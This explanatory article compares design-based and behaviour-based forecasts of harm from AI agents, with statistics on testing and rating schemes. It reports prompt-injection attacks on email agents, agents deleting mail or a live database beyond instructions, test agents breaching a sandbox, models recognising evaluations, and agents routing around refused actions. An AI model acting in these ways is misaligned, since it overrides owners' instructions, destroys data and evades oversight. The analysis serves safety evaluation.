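# Predicting AI deployment harms from design features versus observed behaviour

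## Judging an AI system by its design or by its behaviour

Before an organisation deploys an AI system, someone usually has to estimate what harm it might do. They can base the estimate on the system's design, including the type of model, the computing power used to train it, the data and tools it can access, and how much it is allowed to do before a person approves. They can also base it on how the system behaved in testing or earlier use. Developers and regulators use both kinds of evidence, which can support different estimates for the same system.

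### An email assistant, assessed twice

For an email assistant that can read a mailbox, open web pages and send messages in its owner's name, the permissions are the quickest thing to check. Google publishes a list of the permissions that a program may request for a Gmail account. The read-only permission lets a program view messages and settings, and the send permission lets it send mail for the user. The broader "modify" permission covers reading, composing and sending, but only full access lets a program delete mail permanently without moving it to the trash first.

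Suppose the assistant has the read-only and send permissions and a web browser. Several conclusions follow before anybody has run it. It can forward any message in the mailbox to any address. It can also pass data out through the browser, since a web address can carry text to the server it points to. Strangers can put words in front of it, because anyone can write to the mailbox or publish a page. And it cannot delete the owner's mail, however badly the language model inside it performs, because Google's servers will not carry out the request. (This assumes that the browser is not itself signed in to the mailbox, a detail that does not appear in a list of permissions.)

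Trial runs can measure how often an attack on an AI system succeeds. In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in material that an assistant reads, such as an incoming email, so that the assistant follows it as an instruction. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) reports such attacks on email agents, in batches of 20 runs. Attacks seeking private data succeeded in 16 of 20 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 12 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18 with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2. When the researchers left out one component of the attack, the number of successes with GPT-5.2 fell from 16 to 5.

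The permissions determine what could happen, and the runs estimate how often it does. The permissions would be the same with any of the three models inside, so nobody could work out the difference between 12 and 18 from them. The runs cannot rule out deletion, because an assistant that deletes mail once in a thousand runs would very probably get through 20 without doing so.

A measured rate also depends on the test set-up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a company post about its coding assistant, gives results from an outside tester that Anthropic hired. The tester tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three newer Claude models with the product's automatic safety check switched on, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. The attacks and the surrounding software also differed, so the drop from 12 in 20 to 0 in 720 can't be attributed entirely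 to better models.

In February 2026, an AI assistant that had worked well in a trial deleted emails from the real inbox of Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta (work on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions). Yue had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, on a test inbox, where it worked well for weeks and gained her trust, according to the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then gave it access to her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting mail. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, relays her explanation that the real inbox was too large for the cautionary instructions she had used in the pilot. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang,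 Alam and colleagues, 2026), which collected 253 reports of such failures, gives a little more detail. The assistant compacted its context, meaning it shortened its running record of the session to make room, and lost the instruction only to suggest deletions. It then deleted more than 200 emails.

Checking the permissions would have shown that deletion was possible. Weeks of good runs suggested that it was rare, which may well have been true for a small inbox. Neither assessment accounted for the size of the real mailbox.

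### Terms

A *design feature* is a property that a person can read from a system's description before running it: its architecture, training compute, access, autonomy or built-in limits, such as the assistant's read-only permission. A *design-based forecast* predicts harm from design features alone, for example that an assistant able to read and send mail will eventually leak some. A *behaviour-based forecast* predicts harm from what the system did in tests or earlier use. For example, someone might predict that the assistant will follow some of the planted instructions that strangers send it because it followed such instructions in 12 of 20 runs.

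An *agent*, as Wang and colleagues use the word, is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight. Under that stricter definition, the email assistant would stop being an agent as soon as its owner had to approve every message. The looser definition is more useful here because it allows any degree of oversight, which is one of the things a forecaster wants to vary.

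*Access* covers the data, tools, credentials and networks that a system can reach, and *autonomy* is how much it may do before a person approves. The two can vary independently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe an agent with little access and a lot of autonomy, which can call only a calculator but runs all day without supervision. Another agent may have many tools and still ask its user for feedback as it works. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision that developers make, separate from the model's capability, and grade it by the role left to the user.

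*Capability* is what a model can do when it tries, and *propensity* is what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses nearly the same definitions. For example, the assistant's model may be capable of writing a convincing phishing email, but whether it writes one because a web page contained a request for it is a question of propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion than its skills suggest. It also reports that predictions of performance improved when they included propensities as well as capabilities. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice requires providers of AI models to examine propensities, such as a tendency to make up facts,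 as a source of risk beyond capabilities. By the definition that Bengio and colleagues use, alignment is itself a propensity, so a description of a system is not enough to establish whether it is aligned.

A *hazard* is a feature of the system or its surroundings that makes a harm possible. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Wang and colleagues model the hazard there as a test suite connected to that database, so that running the tests, an ordinary thing for a programmer to do, wiped the records. In Yue's case the hazard was a long inbox. Hazards of this sort lie with whoever installs the system, and a developer's description of its product may not mention them. (Usage varies: the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) applies "AI hazard" to potential danger in general, as opposed to actual harm.)

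Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, think that observing behaviour is indispensable for judging agents, even with a good description of their design. An image classifier maps one input to one output, whereas an agent takes a series of steps that depend on what it meets along the way, and they hold that nobody can exhaustively predict such behaviour from the design. They also warn that failing to detect a capacity in testing does not establish its absence. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called *evaluation awareness*, may also change how it acts. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier.

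### Safeguards on paper and in use

An approval step is part of a system's design, but its value depends on how the model and the owner behave. If the email assistant's description includes "asks the owner before sending", a design-based assessment might wrongly rule out messages the owner did not want. Yue's approval step was a sentence in the model's instructions, and it was lost when the assistant shortened its record. A developer can instead write software that holds back each action until the owner clicks to approve it. The safeguard then depends much less on the model's obedience and more on the owner's attention.

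Anthropic has measured how much attention people pay to permission requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see, but most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove much. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was promoting an automatic check to replace manual approval. The testers also had no project of their own at stake, so people guarding their own mail may do better. Even so, a 5% refusal rate is much lower than the description "a person approves every action" suggests.

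Wang and colleagues got the opposite result from what looks like the same feature. They rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran five models on them, and none of the models did any harm when user confirmation was required. But the user was simulated and approved only what the task called for. How much an approval step stops depends on who is approving, and Anthropic's tired testers stopped very little. The line between design and behaviour is therefore a matter of degree. If Google never granted a permission, that limit holds whatever anyone does afterwards, while a request in the prompt works only as long as the model complies.

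### Hits, misses and false alarms

No later event can refute the statement "This assistant could leak mail." A forecast can be scored only if it names a system, a harm and a period, as in "This assistant will leak its owners' private mail within a year." A forecast is a *hit* if the harm occurs and a *false alarm* if it doesn't. A *miss* is a harm that occurs though nobody forecast it. In a correct all-clear, which attracts little notice, no harm is forecast and none occurs.

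The two methods can err in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, 100 firms install assistants with permission to delete mail, and three of them lose mail in the first year. A forecaster who relies on the permission and predicts a loss at every firm has three hits, 97 false alarms and no misses. Another, relying on trial runs in which no mail was lost, predicts no losses and has three misses but no false alarms. Which record is better depends on how harmful it is to lose mail compared with doing without the assistant.

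False alarms are hard to confirm. The predicted harm may have gone unreported, or the forecast may have prevented it by persuading a firm to withdraw the permission. Near misses, events that could have ended in harm but did not, are also hard to classify. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition of an incident, and notes that the field had no agreed definition as of July 2025. If an assistant drafts a message full of passwords and the owner catches it before it is sent, a forecast of leaked passwords has not come true, but it had some basis.

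A forecast can also get the harm right and the cause wrong. If someone had warned Yue in January that an attacker's email would trick her assistant into destroying her mail, the natural response would have been to filter out planted instructions. She did lose mail, but no attacker was involved, so the filter would have found nothing to remove. Scoring the forecast as simply correct would give credit for advice that would not have helped.

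Wang and colleagues offer an exact version of what it means to name a cause. For a given model, they compare how often the harm *h* occurs when the experimenter puts the hazard *H* into an environment and when the experimenter takes it out, with everything else the same:

τ = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the hazard rather than merely observing it. If τ is above zero, the hazard raises the rate of harm for that model. This tests whether a hazard can cause harm. Planted instructions and long inboxes might both raise the rate, and investigators could then determine which one caused the harm in a particular mailbox only from that day's logs.

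### Forecasts before the event and judgements after it

Yue studies the failures of AI systems for a living, but weeks of watching the assistant handle a small inbox did not lead her to expect that a full one might overwhelm it. That risk has seemed obvious since February 2026, and Yue herself called her oversight a "rookie mistake".

A dated forecast is stronger evidence than a judgement made after the event because it specifies the system, the harm and the cause before anyone knows whether they are right. After the event, people can search dozens of design features for one that fits. They rarely check how many assistants with the same feature did no harm, and incident records don't include that number. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) point out that *The Agent Incident Registry*, their catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, has no count of the systems in use, and that people seldom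 report controls that worked.

Incident records can contain factual errors. When Wang and colleagues checked their 253 records against the most detailed source available, 168 needed no change and 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. A wrong model name matters for a behaviour-based forecast because it leads the reader to the test results of a different model. In one of the two conflicting cases, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation found human error, so someone scoring forecasts from headlines would have wrongly counted a prediction of this harm as correct.

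Tests that researchers build after an incident share some of this weakness. Wang and colleagues reproduced the reported harm in 89% of their 108 attempts, sometimes only after switching to older models or repairing the test. This is good evidence that the hazards they rebuilt can produce the harm, but much weaker evidence that testers who had not read the reports would have thought to include them.

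### Realised and demonstrated harm

Any score also depends on what counts as the harm having occurred. Kumar and colleagues call a harm *realised* only when a real party suffered the consequence, and *demonstrated* when someone showed that it could be done. The Replit deletion counts as realised because a customer lost data. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on the email. The paper describing the attack calls it a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues list it as demonstrated because they found no record of a customer being harmed.

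Realised and potential harms tend to become public in different ways. In the catalogue, 202 records concern attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, and 179 of them involve realised harm. The other 285 come from researchers' demonstrations and from flaws reported to the vendor, and only five of these involve realised harm. In one of the five, a research demonstration ran code on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to it. The overall share of realised harm, 38%, depends mostly on how many records of each kind the catalogue holds, so it is a poor measure of the risk of using an agent.

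Whether a forecast looks good can depend on which incidents it is judged against. Wang and colleagues narrowed their collection to 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose led to the harm. Of the 89 that researchers had demonstrated on products already on sale, 76 were prompt injection. Of the 72 that did real damage, two were prompt injection and 62 had no attacker. A forecaster who had warned only of prompt injection would therefore look excellent against the demonstrations and very poor against the real damage. The second judgement may be too harsh, because Wang and colleagues count ten attack campaigns from threat reports separately from the 72, and because some harms are harder to notice than others. An owner whose assistant has quietly copied the mailbox to a stranger may never find out, whereas one whose inbox is empty knows at once.

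## What follows from a specification and what follows from a sample of tests

A forecast of harm combines three quantities: how often a situation arises, how likely the system is to do something harmful in it, and how much the harm costs. For one session of use, the expected harm is a sum over all the situations *s* that the system might meet:

E[harm] = Σ Pr(*s*) × Pr(harmful act | *s*) × loss(*s*)

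Suppose that one in 1,000 of the email assistant's sessions includes a message with planted instructions, and that a leak costs the owner $500. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up private data in 12 of the 20 attacks described above, so the chance that an attack causes a leak is about 0.6. Multiplying these three figures gives an expected loss of $0.30 per session. Suppose also that one session in 10,000 involves an inbox long enough to confuse the assistant, which then deletes mail one time in ten, at a cost of $2,000. That adds $0.02 per session, bringing the expected loss over a million sessions to $320,000. All of the inputs to this estimate are hypothetical except the 0.6, which comes from the tests.

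### Which terms a design can settle

Withholding the permission to delete sets the middle factor to zero for deletion in every situation, including those nobody has thought of. A design can also cap the loss. An assistant with Gmail's "modify" permission can move mail to the trash, where the owner may still find it, but can't delete it permanently. A limit of ten outgoing messages an hour restricts how much the assistant can leak before somebody notices. Occasionally a design removes the situation itself. An assistant that opens only mail from the owner's contacts will rarely read a stranger's instructions, unless the stranger has taken over a contact's account.

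If the design leaves a harmful act possible, a forecaster who has only the specification can set the act's probability to 1. In the example, this raises the expected loss due to planted instructions from $0.30 to $0.50, which is still fairly close, but it raises the expected loss due to long inboxes tenfold, from $0.02 to $0.20. Even this pessimistic forecast needs a figure for how often each situation arises, which the specification doesn't contain.

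Tests can estimate the middle factor, but only for the situations that testers stage. All 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained an attack, so they can't be used to estimate how many real mailboxes contain one. Estimating that requires records of actual mail, and the number can change as soon as attackers find the assistant worth attacking.

### Harms that need something the system cannot reach

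A specification supports its firmest conclusion when the system lacks something that the harm requires:

1. The harm needs a resource R, such as permission to delete mail.
2. The system cannot reach R.
3. Therefore nothing the model does can cause the harm.

The conclusion drawn from the specification covers every possible behaviour, including that of a confused model, a model under an attacker's control, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. No number of tests could support a claim that broad. The reasoning is also valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise.

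Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest a way to quantify that doubt. They were writing about software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls. An analyst estimates the probability that an assumption holds and conservatively supposes that the system fails if the assumption is false. If an engineer is 99% sure that the assistant cannot delete mail, the argument leaves up to a 1% chance of deletion. That 1% is the chance that the limit is missing for every user at once, not a failure rate per session. The engineer may also be too confident. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, remarks that expensive analyses showing accidents to be improbable enough are "so often wrong".

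The premise that the system cannot reach R fails if the list of what it can access is incomplete. For instance, the assistant's browser might be signed in to the mailbox. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENT-RISK*, a study of changes to agents already in use, that shared memory, budgets or tools can link one agent to another. An assistant without permission to delete could leave a note in a shared file, and a second agent with that permission could act on it.

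Littlewood and Strigini observe that a mathematical proof about software applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which the real ones may not match. Similarly, a list of permissions may include limits that are not enforced. Requesting a deletion with the assistant's own credentials would check this. One refusal from Google's server is far better evidence than one run in which the model behaves well, because the server's response depends on the credentials, not on the mailbox's contents.

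Other harms require no resource that a designer could withhold. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested whether Claude models would explain how to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. In these cases the answer itself does the damage, and a chatbot has to be able to produce text. A developer can add a filter for dangerous answers, but filters also make mistakes, and someone has to measure how many.

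A model's reach can also grow while its specification stays the same. Suppose a company runs an agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems, and the sandbox has a flaw that nobody knows about. A weak model will never find the flaw, but a stronger one might, and the premise "the system cannot reach R" then becomes false without any change to the list of permissions. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) notes that malicious software has already exploited the virtual machines that analysts use to contain it, but leaves open whether AI agents could do the same. A few months later, OpenAI's supposedly isolated test agents attacked an outside company's systems. An argument from access therefore needs rechecking whenever the developer replaces the model, even if nothing else about the product has changed.

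### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*, which says that after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than this bound, *n* trials would produce no failures less than one time in 20. The true rate could be far lower, or zero.

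According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators expect companies to apply it to side effects that never occurred in a trial. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates AI systems that learn by trial and error, uses the exact version of the bound. To show with 90% confidence that a system fails less than 5% of the time, a tester needs 45 episodes with no failures. One failure raises the requirement to 77 episodes, and two raise it to 105.

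These numbers are small because 5% is a high failure rate. A thousand clean trials lower the bound to 0.3%, but at a million sessions a day that still allows up to 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10 million takes about 30 million clean trials, and a service of that size could still fail once every ten days.

The expected number of failures depends as much on the scale of use as on the failure rate. After *n* clean trials, the bound on expected failures over *N* sessions is 3*N*/*n*. For an office that runs 300 sessions a year, the same thousand clean trials give a bound of 0.9 failures a year, which may well be good enough for an assistant that sorts mail. The same test record may be nearly useless to the developer, because the bound grows in proportion to the number of sessions across all customers.

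A rare failure will probably escape testing. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a sample of one million is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 10%. Once the system is handling a million conversations a day, the chance of seeing it within 30 days is about 95%. Such a failure can therefore appear only after release even if the model hasn't changed.

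### Older results on very reliable software

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement for aircraft, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system with that failure rate would fail on average once in about 10 billion hours. Observing a single failure would take more than 1.1 million years on average with one test copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

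Fixing faults during testing does not help much. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one experimental program, which became more reliable with each repair, and calculated that it would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but that finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years. They found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If each test lasts a tenth of a second, a system that takes ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while one that takes one input a day needs about 16 months. The office with 300 sessions a year benefits in the same way, because a modest test can cover as many sessions as it has in a year.

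Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the chance that a program runs for another *t* hours after *t₀* hours without failure is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. By the same reasoning, after a million conversations without failure, a failure in the next million is about as likely as not.

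An observer who starts with good reasons for trusting the program can conclude more, and knowledge of the design might supply such reasons. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it would add much. If a development method has produced a satisfactory product in each of ten projects, the same sort of calculation gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will be unsatisfactory, in a field that requires failure rates of one in a billion. They add that a repair can introduce new faults, so part of the earlier record no longer counts once a developer changes the program. AI developers who update a model every few weeks face the same difficulty.

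The only solution they saw was to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Guidelines for British nuclear plants set one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest rate that could be assumed for safety software, so the plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. Withholding a permission from an AI assistant is an easy way to apply the same idea.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question 20 years later. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and Littlewood and Strigini rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them. But they thought the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment was sound and whether the procedure for judging each output was right.

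That second worry is especially serious for AI, because testers often use another language model as the judge. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) warn that a judge that misses failures makes the system look safer than it is. They correct for this by checking a sample of the judge's verdicts against accurate labels. In an experiment with records of coding agents, the correction reduced the number of accurate labels needed from 3,045 to 896 but increased the number of sessions needed from 3,045 to 8,943.

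### Getting more information from each trial

Counting failures misses queries that produced a harmless answer in the test but might produce a harmful one once in a thousand attempts. Jones and colleagues therefore use each query's probability of producing a harmful answer instead of a pass or fail. They take the ten riskiest queries in a test set, fit a line relating each query's risk to its rarity, and extend the line to estimate the risk of the riskiest query in a much larger set.

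Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. This is better than waiting for the failure to appear, but a factor of ten is a wide margin when the harm is serious. The method also assumes that queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution.

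Other methods need fewer samples to measure rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) generates answers with a second model, chosen to produce the harmful answer more often, and corrects for the difference between its probabilities and those of the original. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use no second model and instead keep shifting their sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for the harmful result. These methods estimate the middle factor in the sum at the start of this section, the chance of harm in a given situation, more precisely, but they don't estimate how often users will create that situation.

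### Three conditions for inferring safety from tests

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three conditions for any inference from test results to behaviour in use. (*Red-teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.)

*Statistical sufficiency* requires enough trials to tell a real difference from chance. Kaur checked the sizes of eight published test suites against assumed harm rates. If a model does harm on 1% of prompts, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of finding no harm below 5%, and seven of the eight are large enough. If the rate is 0.1%, a suite needs almost 3,000 prompts, and the largest has 2,100. At that lower rate, AdvBench, a widely cited suite of 520 harmful requests, would find no harm 59% of the time.

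Comparing the harm rates of two models is harder than bounding the rate of one. Each of the eight suites has less than an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate, and for AdvBench the chance is about 23%. Kaur does not conclude that the suites are useless. A clean result on AdvBench, meaning no harmful answers, supports an upper bound of about one harmful answer in 174. If the rate in question is 1%, a clean result is also stronger evidence of safety than a single harmful answer would be of danger.

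The calculation assumes independent trials, but prompts that share a template or a scenario are not independent. The 720 failed attacks on Claude Code mentioned above consisted of 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. Treating them as 720 independent trials gives a bound of about 0.4%. If all ten repeats of a scenario were certain to have the same result, there were effectively only 72 trials, and the bound would be about 4%. The correct bound is presumably between the two, and calculating it requires data on how much the repeats varied.

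Skilled attackers can reduce the need for huge samples. Kaur gives a hypothetical campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 items to provide the same evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%. But a campaign that is just as likely to break an acceptable model as an unsafe one provides no evidence. To learn which kind of campaign they have, testers must try it on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result.

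*Distributional validity* requires the test inputs to represent the inputs the system will receive in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of textual similarity, prompts within the suites scored about 0.18 against each other but less than 0.06 against the real queries. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the real queries came from ordinary users, while a suite of attacks should resemble attackers' queries. Kaur knew of no large public sample of those.

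A clean test record on one distribution of inputs places no limit on harm in another unless there is a reason to expect the results to carry over. Suppose a system fails only on long inboxes, which make up almost none of the tests but nearly all of the use. It can pass any number of tests and still fail almost every day in use.

*Structural generalisation* requires that good results reflect a lasting property of the system rather than familiarity with the test. A model may refuse a dangerous request in its usual wording but comply when the same request is put in the past tense, in another language or as part of a role-play. Testing more prompts in the usual wording would not reveal this. Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, can also violate this condition. Aonzo and colleagues warn that agents that can search files may find traces of the testing software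 in them.

### When access changes after the tests

If somebody widens a system's access after testing it, the tests no longer meet the condition of distributional validity. The old trials may have been numerous enough, and they remain accurate about the old system, but they contain no situations in which the new access mattered. A factor in the sum that the design had held at zero is now unknown. Summer Yue made this type of change when she moved from a test inbox to her real one.

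Test results from before a change in permissions may mislead. Suppose an assistant without permission to delete mail goes through 3,000 runs, and in 50 of them the model tries to delete mail and the server refuses. No mail is lost, so a tester who records only losses reports 3,000 clean runs and an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of loss. When the owner later grants the permission, the rate of deletion might be closer to 50 in 3,000, or 1.7%. A tester who also logged attempted actions would have seen the problem in advance.

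Statistical methods can correct for differences between tests and use, but only within limits. Li and colleagues estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure that testers have not seen before. They can adjust this estimate for such differences by giving more weight to tasks that are more common in use than in the tests. If long inboxes make up 1% of the tests and 10% of the use, each of those tests counts ten times. The tester has to know this ratio, and it must have an upper limit. The method gives no guarantee for situations that never occurred in the tests, because there are no results to weight.

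A change to the agent's memory can matter as much as a new permission. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start an agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 times. The paper then asks how many attempts the agent could make in use with testers still 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the task is at most 1%. The number is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but ten if it keeps its progress after a failure.

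The gap arises because an agent that starts again each time needs four successes in a row, while one that saves its progress can collect them one by one. With a one-in-1,000 chance of success at each step and 100 attempts, the first agent finishes about once in ten billion campaigns and the second about four times in a million. The specification can show which of these agents a customer will have, but the 40 failures cannot. Both figures also rest on the untested assumption that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the tests.

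Forecasts are safer when access is narrowed than when it is widened. Zhao and colleagues show that a forecaster can use records of a permissive system to predict what a stricter one would do, provided that nothing else changes and the agent does not learn of the new rule in advance. Sessions in which the agent never attempted the forbidden action would go exactly as before. If a refusal ends the session, the records also determine the outcome of the remaining cases, as long as they show whether any harm occurred before the point of refusal. But many agents respond to a refusal by trying something else. An assistant that can no longer send a message might put the same text into a web address, and records from when every message went through don't show what it does after a refusal. The forecaster then has to run those cases again under the new rule or assume the worst about them.

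## Rating schemes based on autonomy, access and training compute

An organisation that runs hundreds of agents can't analyse every specification in this much detail. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) accept tailored assessments of each agent as a stopgap but consider them unsustainable in the long term. A rating scheme replaces them with a fixed procedure in which someone enters a few facts about the system, gets a level or score, and looks up the required safeguards or tests.

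### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues illustrate their five user roles with one research agent, changing only the user's role and keeping the model, tools and request the same. The request is for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises an article on request and completes lines of code. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the steps. For example, the user might do the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.

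At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a *consultant*. The agent asks the user which parts of the literature to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over the work. At level 4 the user is an *approver*. The agent picks its own datasets and contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs consent for an action. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read the logs and switch the agent off but has no other control.

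Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability because an agent's autonomy level can change without any change to the model. A very capable agent can operate at a low level if it has to consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can run alone on a simple job. They acknowledge that capability still affects which levels are useful.

The level shows a forecaster where a person could catch a mistake, but it is not enough to rate risk because it leaves out access. An email assistant at level 5 with read-only access cannot delete any mail, while one at level 4 with full access can empty the mailbox after one careless approval. Feng and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one agent can earn money by itself and another can do so after a single click from its user. These two agents have different levels but pose much the same risk. Incident records are needed to find out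 whether agents with higher levels do more harm.

Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*. An outside body, such as a government institute, would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, tools and environment. Adding a tool that can alter a database would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it.

They think reading the agent's code is not enough to assign its level, because the code doesn't show how the agent and its user interact. They suggest an *assisted evaluation*, in which testers first run the agent without help. If it falls short of a set success rate, the testers add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passes. The agent's level corresponds to the least help it needed to pass.

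This procedure seems to make the level depend on capability again. If a developer put a weaker model into the same product, the agent would need more help to pass and would get a lower level, even though the approval steps had not changed. A buyer would be wrong to take that lower level as a sign of safety.

### Scoring a coding agent

Khoo and colleagues, two of whom work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, start from the actions that an agent can carry out alone, such as running code, searching the internet or managing files. (They call these actions "capabilities", which here would mostly come under access.) Each type of action has entries in a register of known risks. An assessor scores the impact *I* and the likelihood *L* of each entry from 1 to 5, and the company sets a minimum for both. An entry requires safeguards if

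*I* ≥ *I*ₘᵢₙ and *L* ≥ *L*ₘᵢₙ

One of Khoo and colleagues' worked examples is Vibe Coder, an imaginary agent that builds small web applications for people who can't program and installs them on a test server. Forty-eight of the register's entries apply to it. They rate the deletion of database tables or files 3 for impact, because the agent reaches only a test server, and 4 for likelihood, because Replit's agent had already done such a thing. Vibe Coder's company requires safeguards for any risk rated at least 3 on both, which includes this one and 24 others. For an imaginary research assistant that only searches the web and writes reports, 10 of 38 entries require safeguards, partly because its company set a higher minimum for likelihood.

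The likelihood score of 4 is based on an incident with another product, so it already combines design with observed behaviour. The impact score of 3 assumes the agent is connected to a test server. An agent connected to a live database, as Replit's was, would need a higher impact score.

Setting separate minimums for impact and likelihood can also rank risks differently from expected harm. A catastrophic but rare risk, with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2, drops off Vibe Coder's list, while a moderate risk that scores 3 on both stays on it. If the catastrophe would do 10,000 times as much harm and is 100 times rarer, its expected harm is 100 times that of the moderate risk.

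Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, instead combine everything into a single number for each action. The assessor lists dimensions of risk *d*, such as privacy or reversibility, and gives each a weight *u*. Within a dimension, each context *c* in which the action might take place has a weight *p* and a risk score *s* between 0 and 1. The total, on a scale from 0 to 100, is

γ = 100 × Σ_*d* *u_d* (Σ_*c* *p_c|d* *s_c,d*) / Σ_*d* *u_d*

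With the sample cut-offs, an action scoring below 30 goes ahead automatically, one from 30 to 60 needs a safeguard such as a confirmation, and one above 60 goes to a person.

Suppose a coding agent is about to run a test suite that wipes database tables, and the assessor is 90% sure the suite is connected to a test copy rather than the live database. The figures in this example are invented.

| Dimension | Weight | Score if test copy | Score if live | Average |
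|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| Lack of oversight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Privacy | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The total is 100 × (0.19 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 2, or 24.5, so the agent runs the tests without asking anyone. If the assessor knew that the database was live, the total would be 65 and a person would have to decide. Averaging keeps the total too low to require that decision, despite a one-in-ten chance of destroying the live data. Satta Chiris and Mishra also measure how unevenly the risk is spread (about 49 out of 100 in this example) and recommend looking at the outliers when the average is low and the spread is high, but their sample cut-offs apply only to the average.

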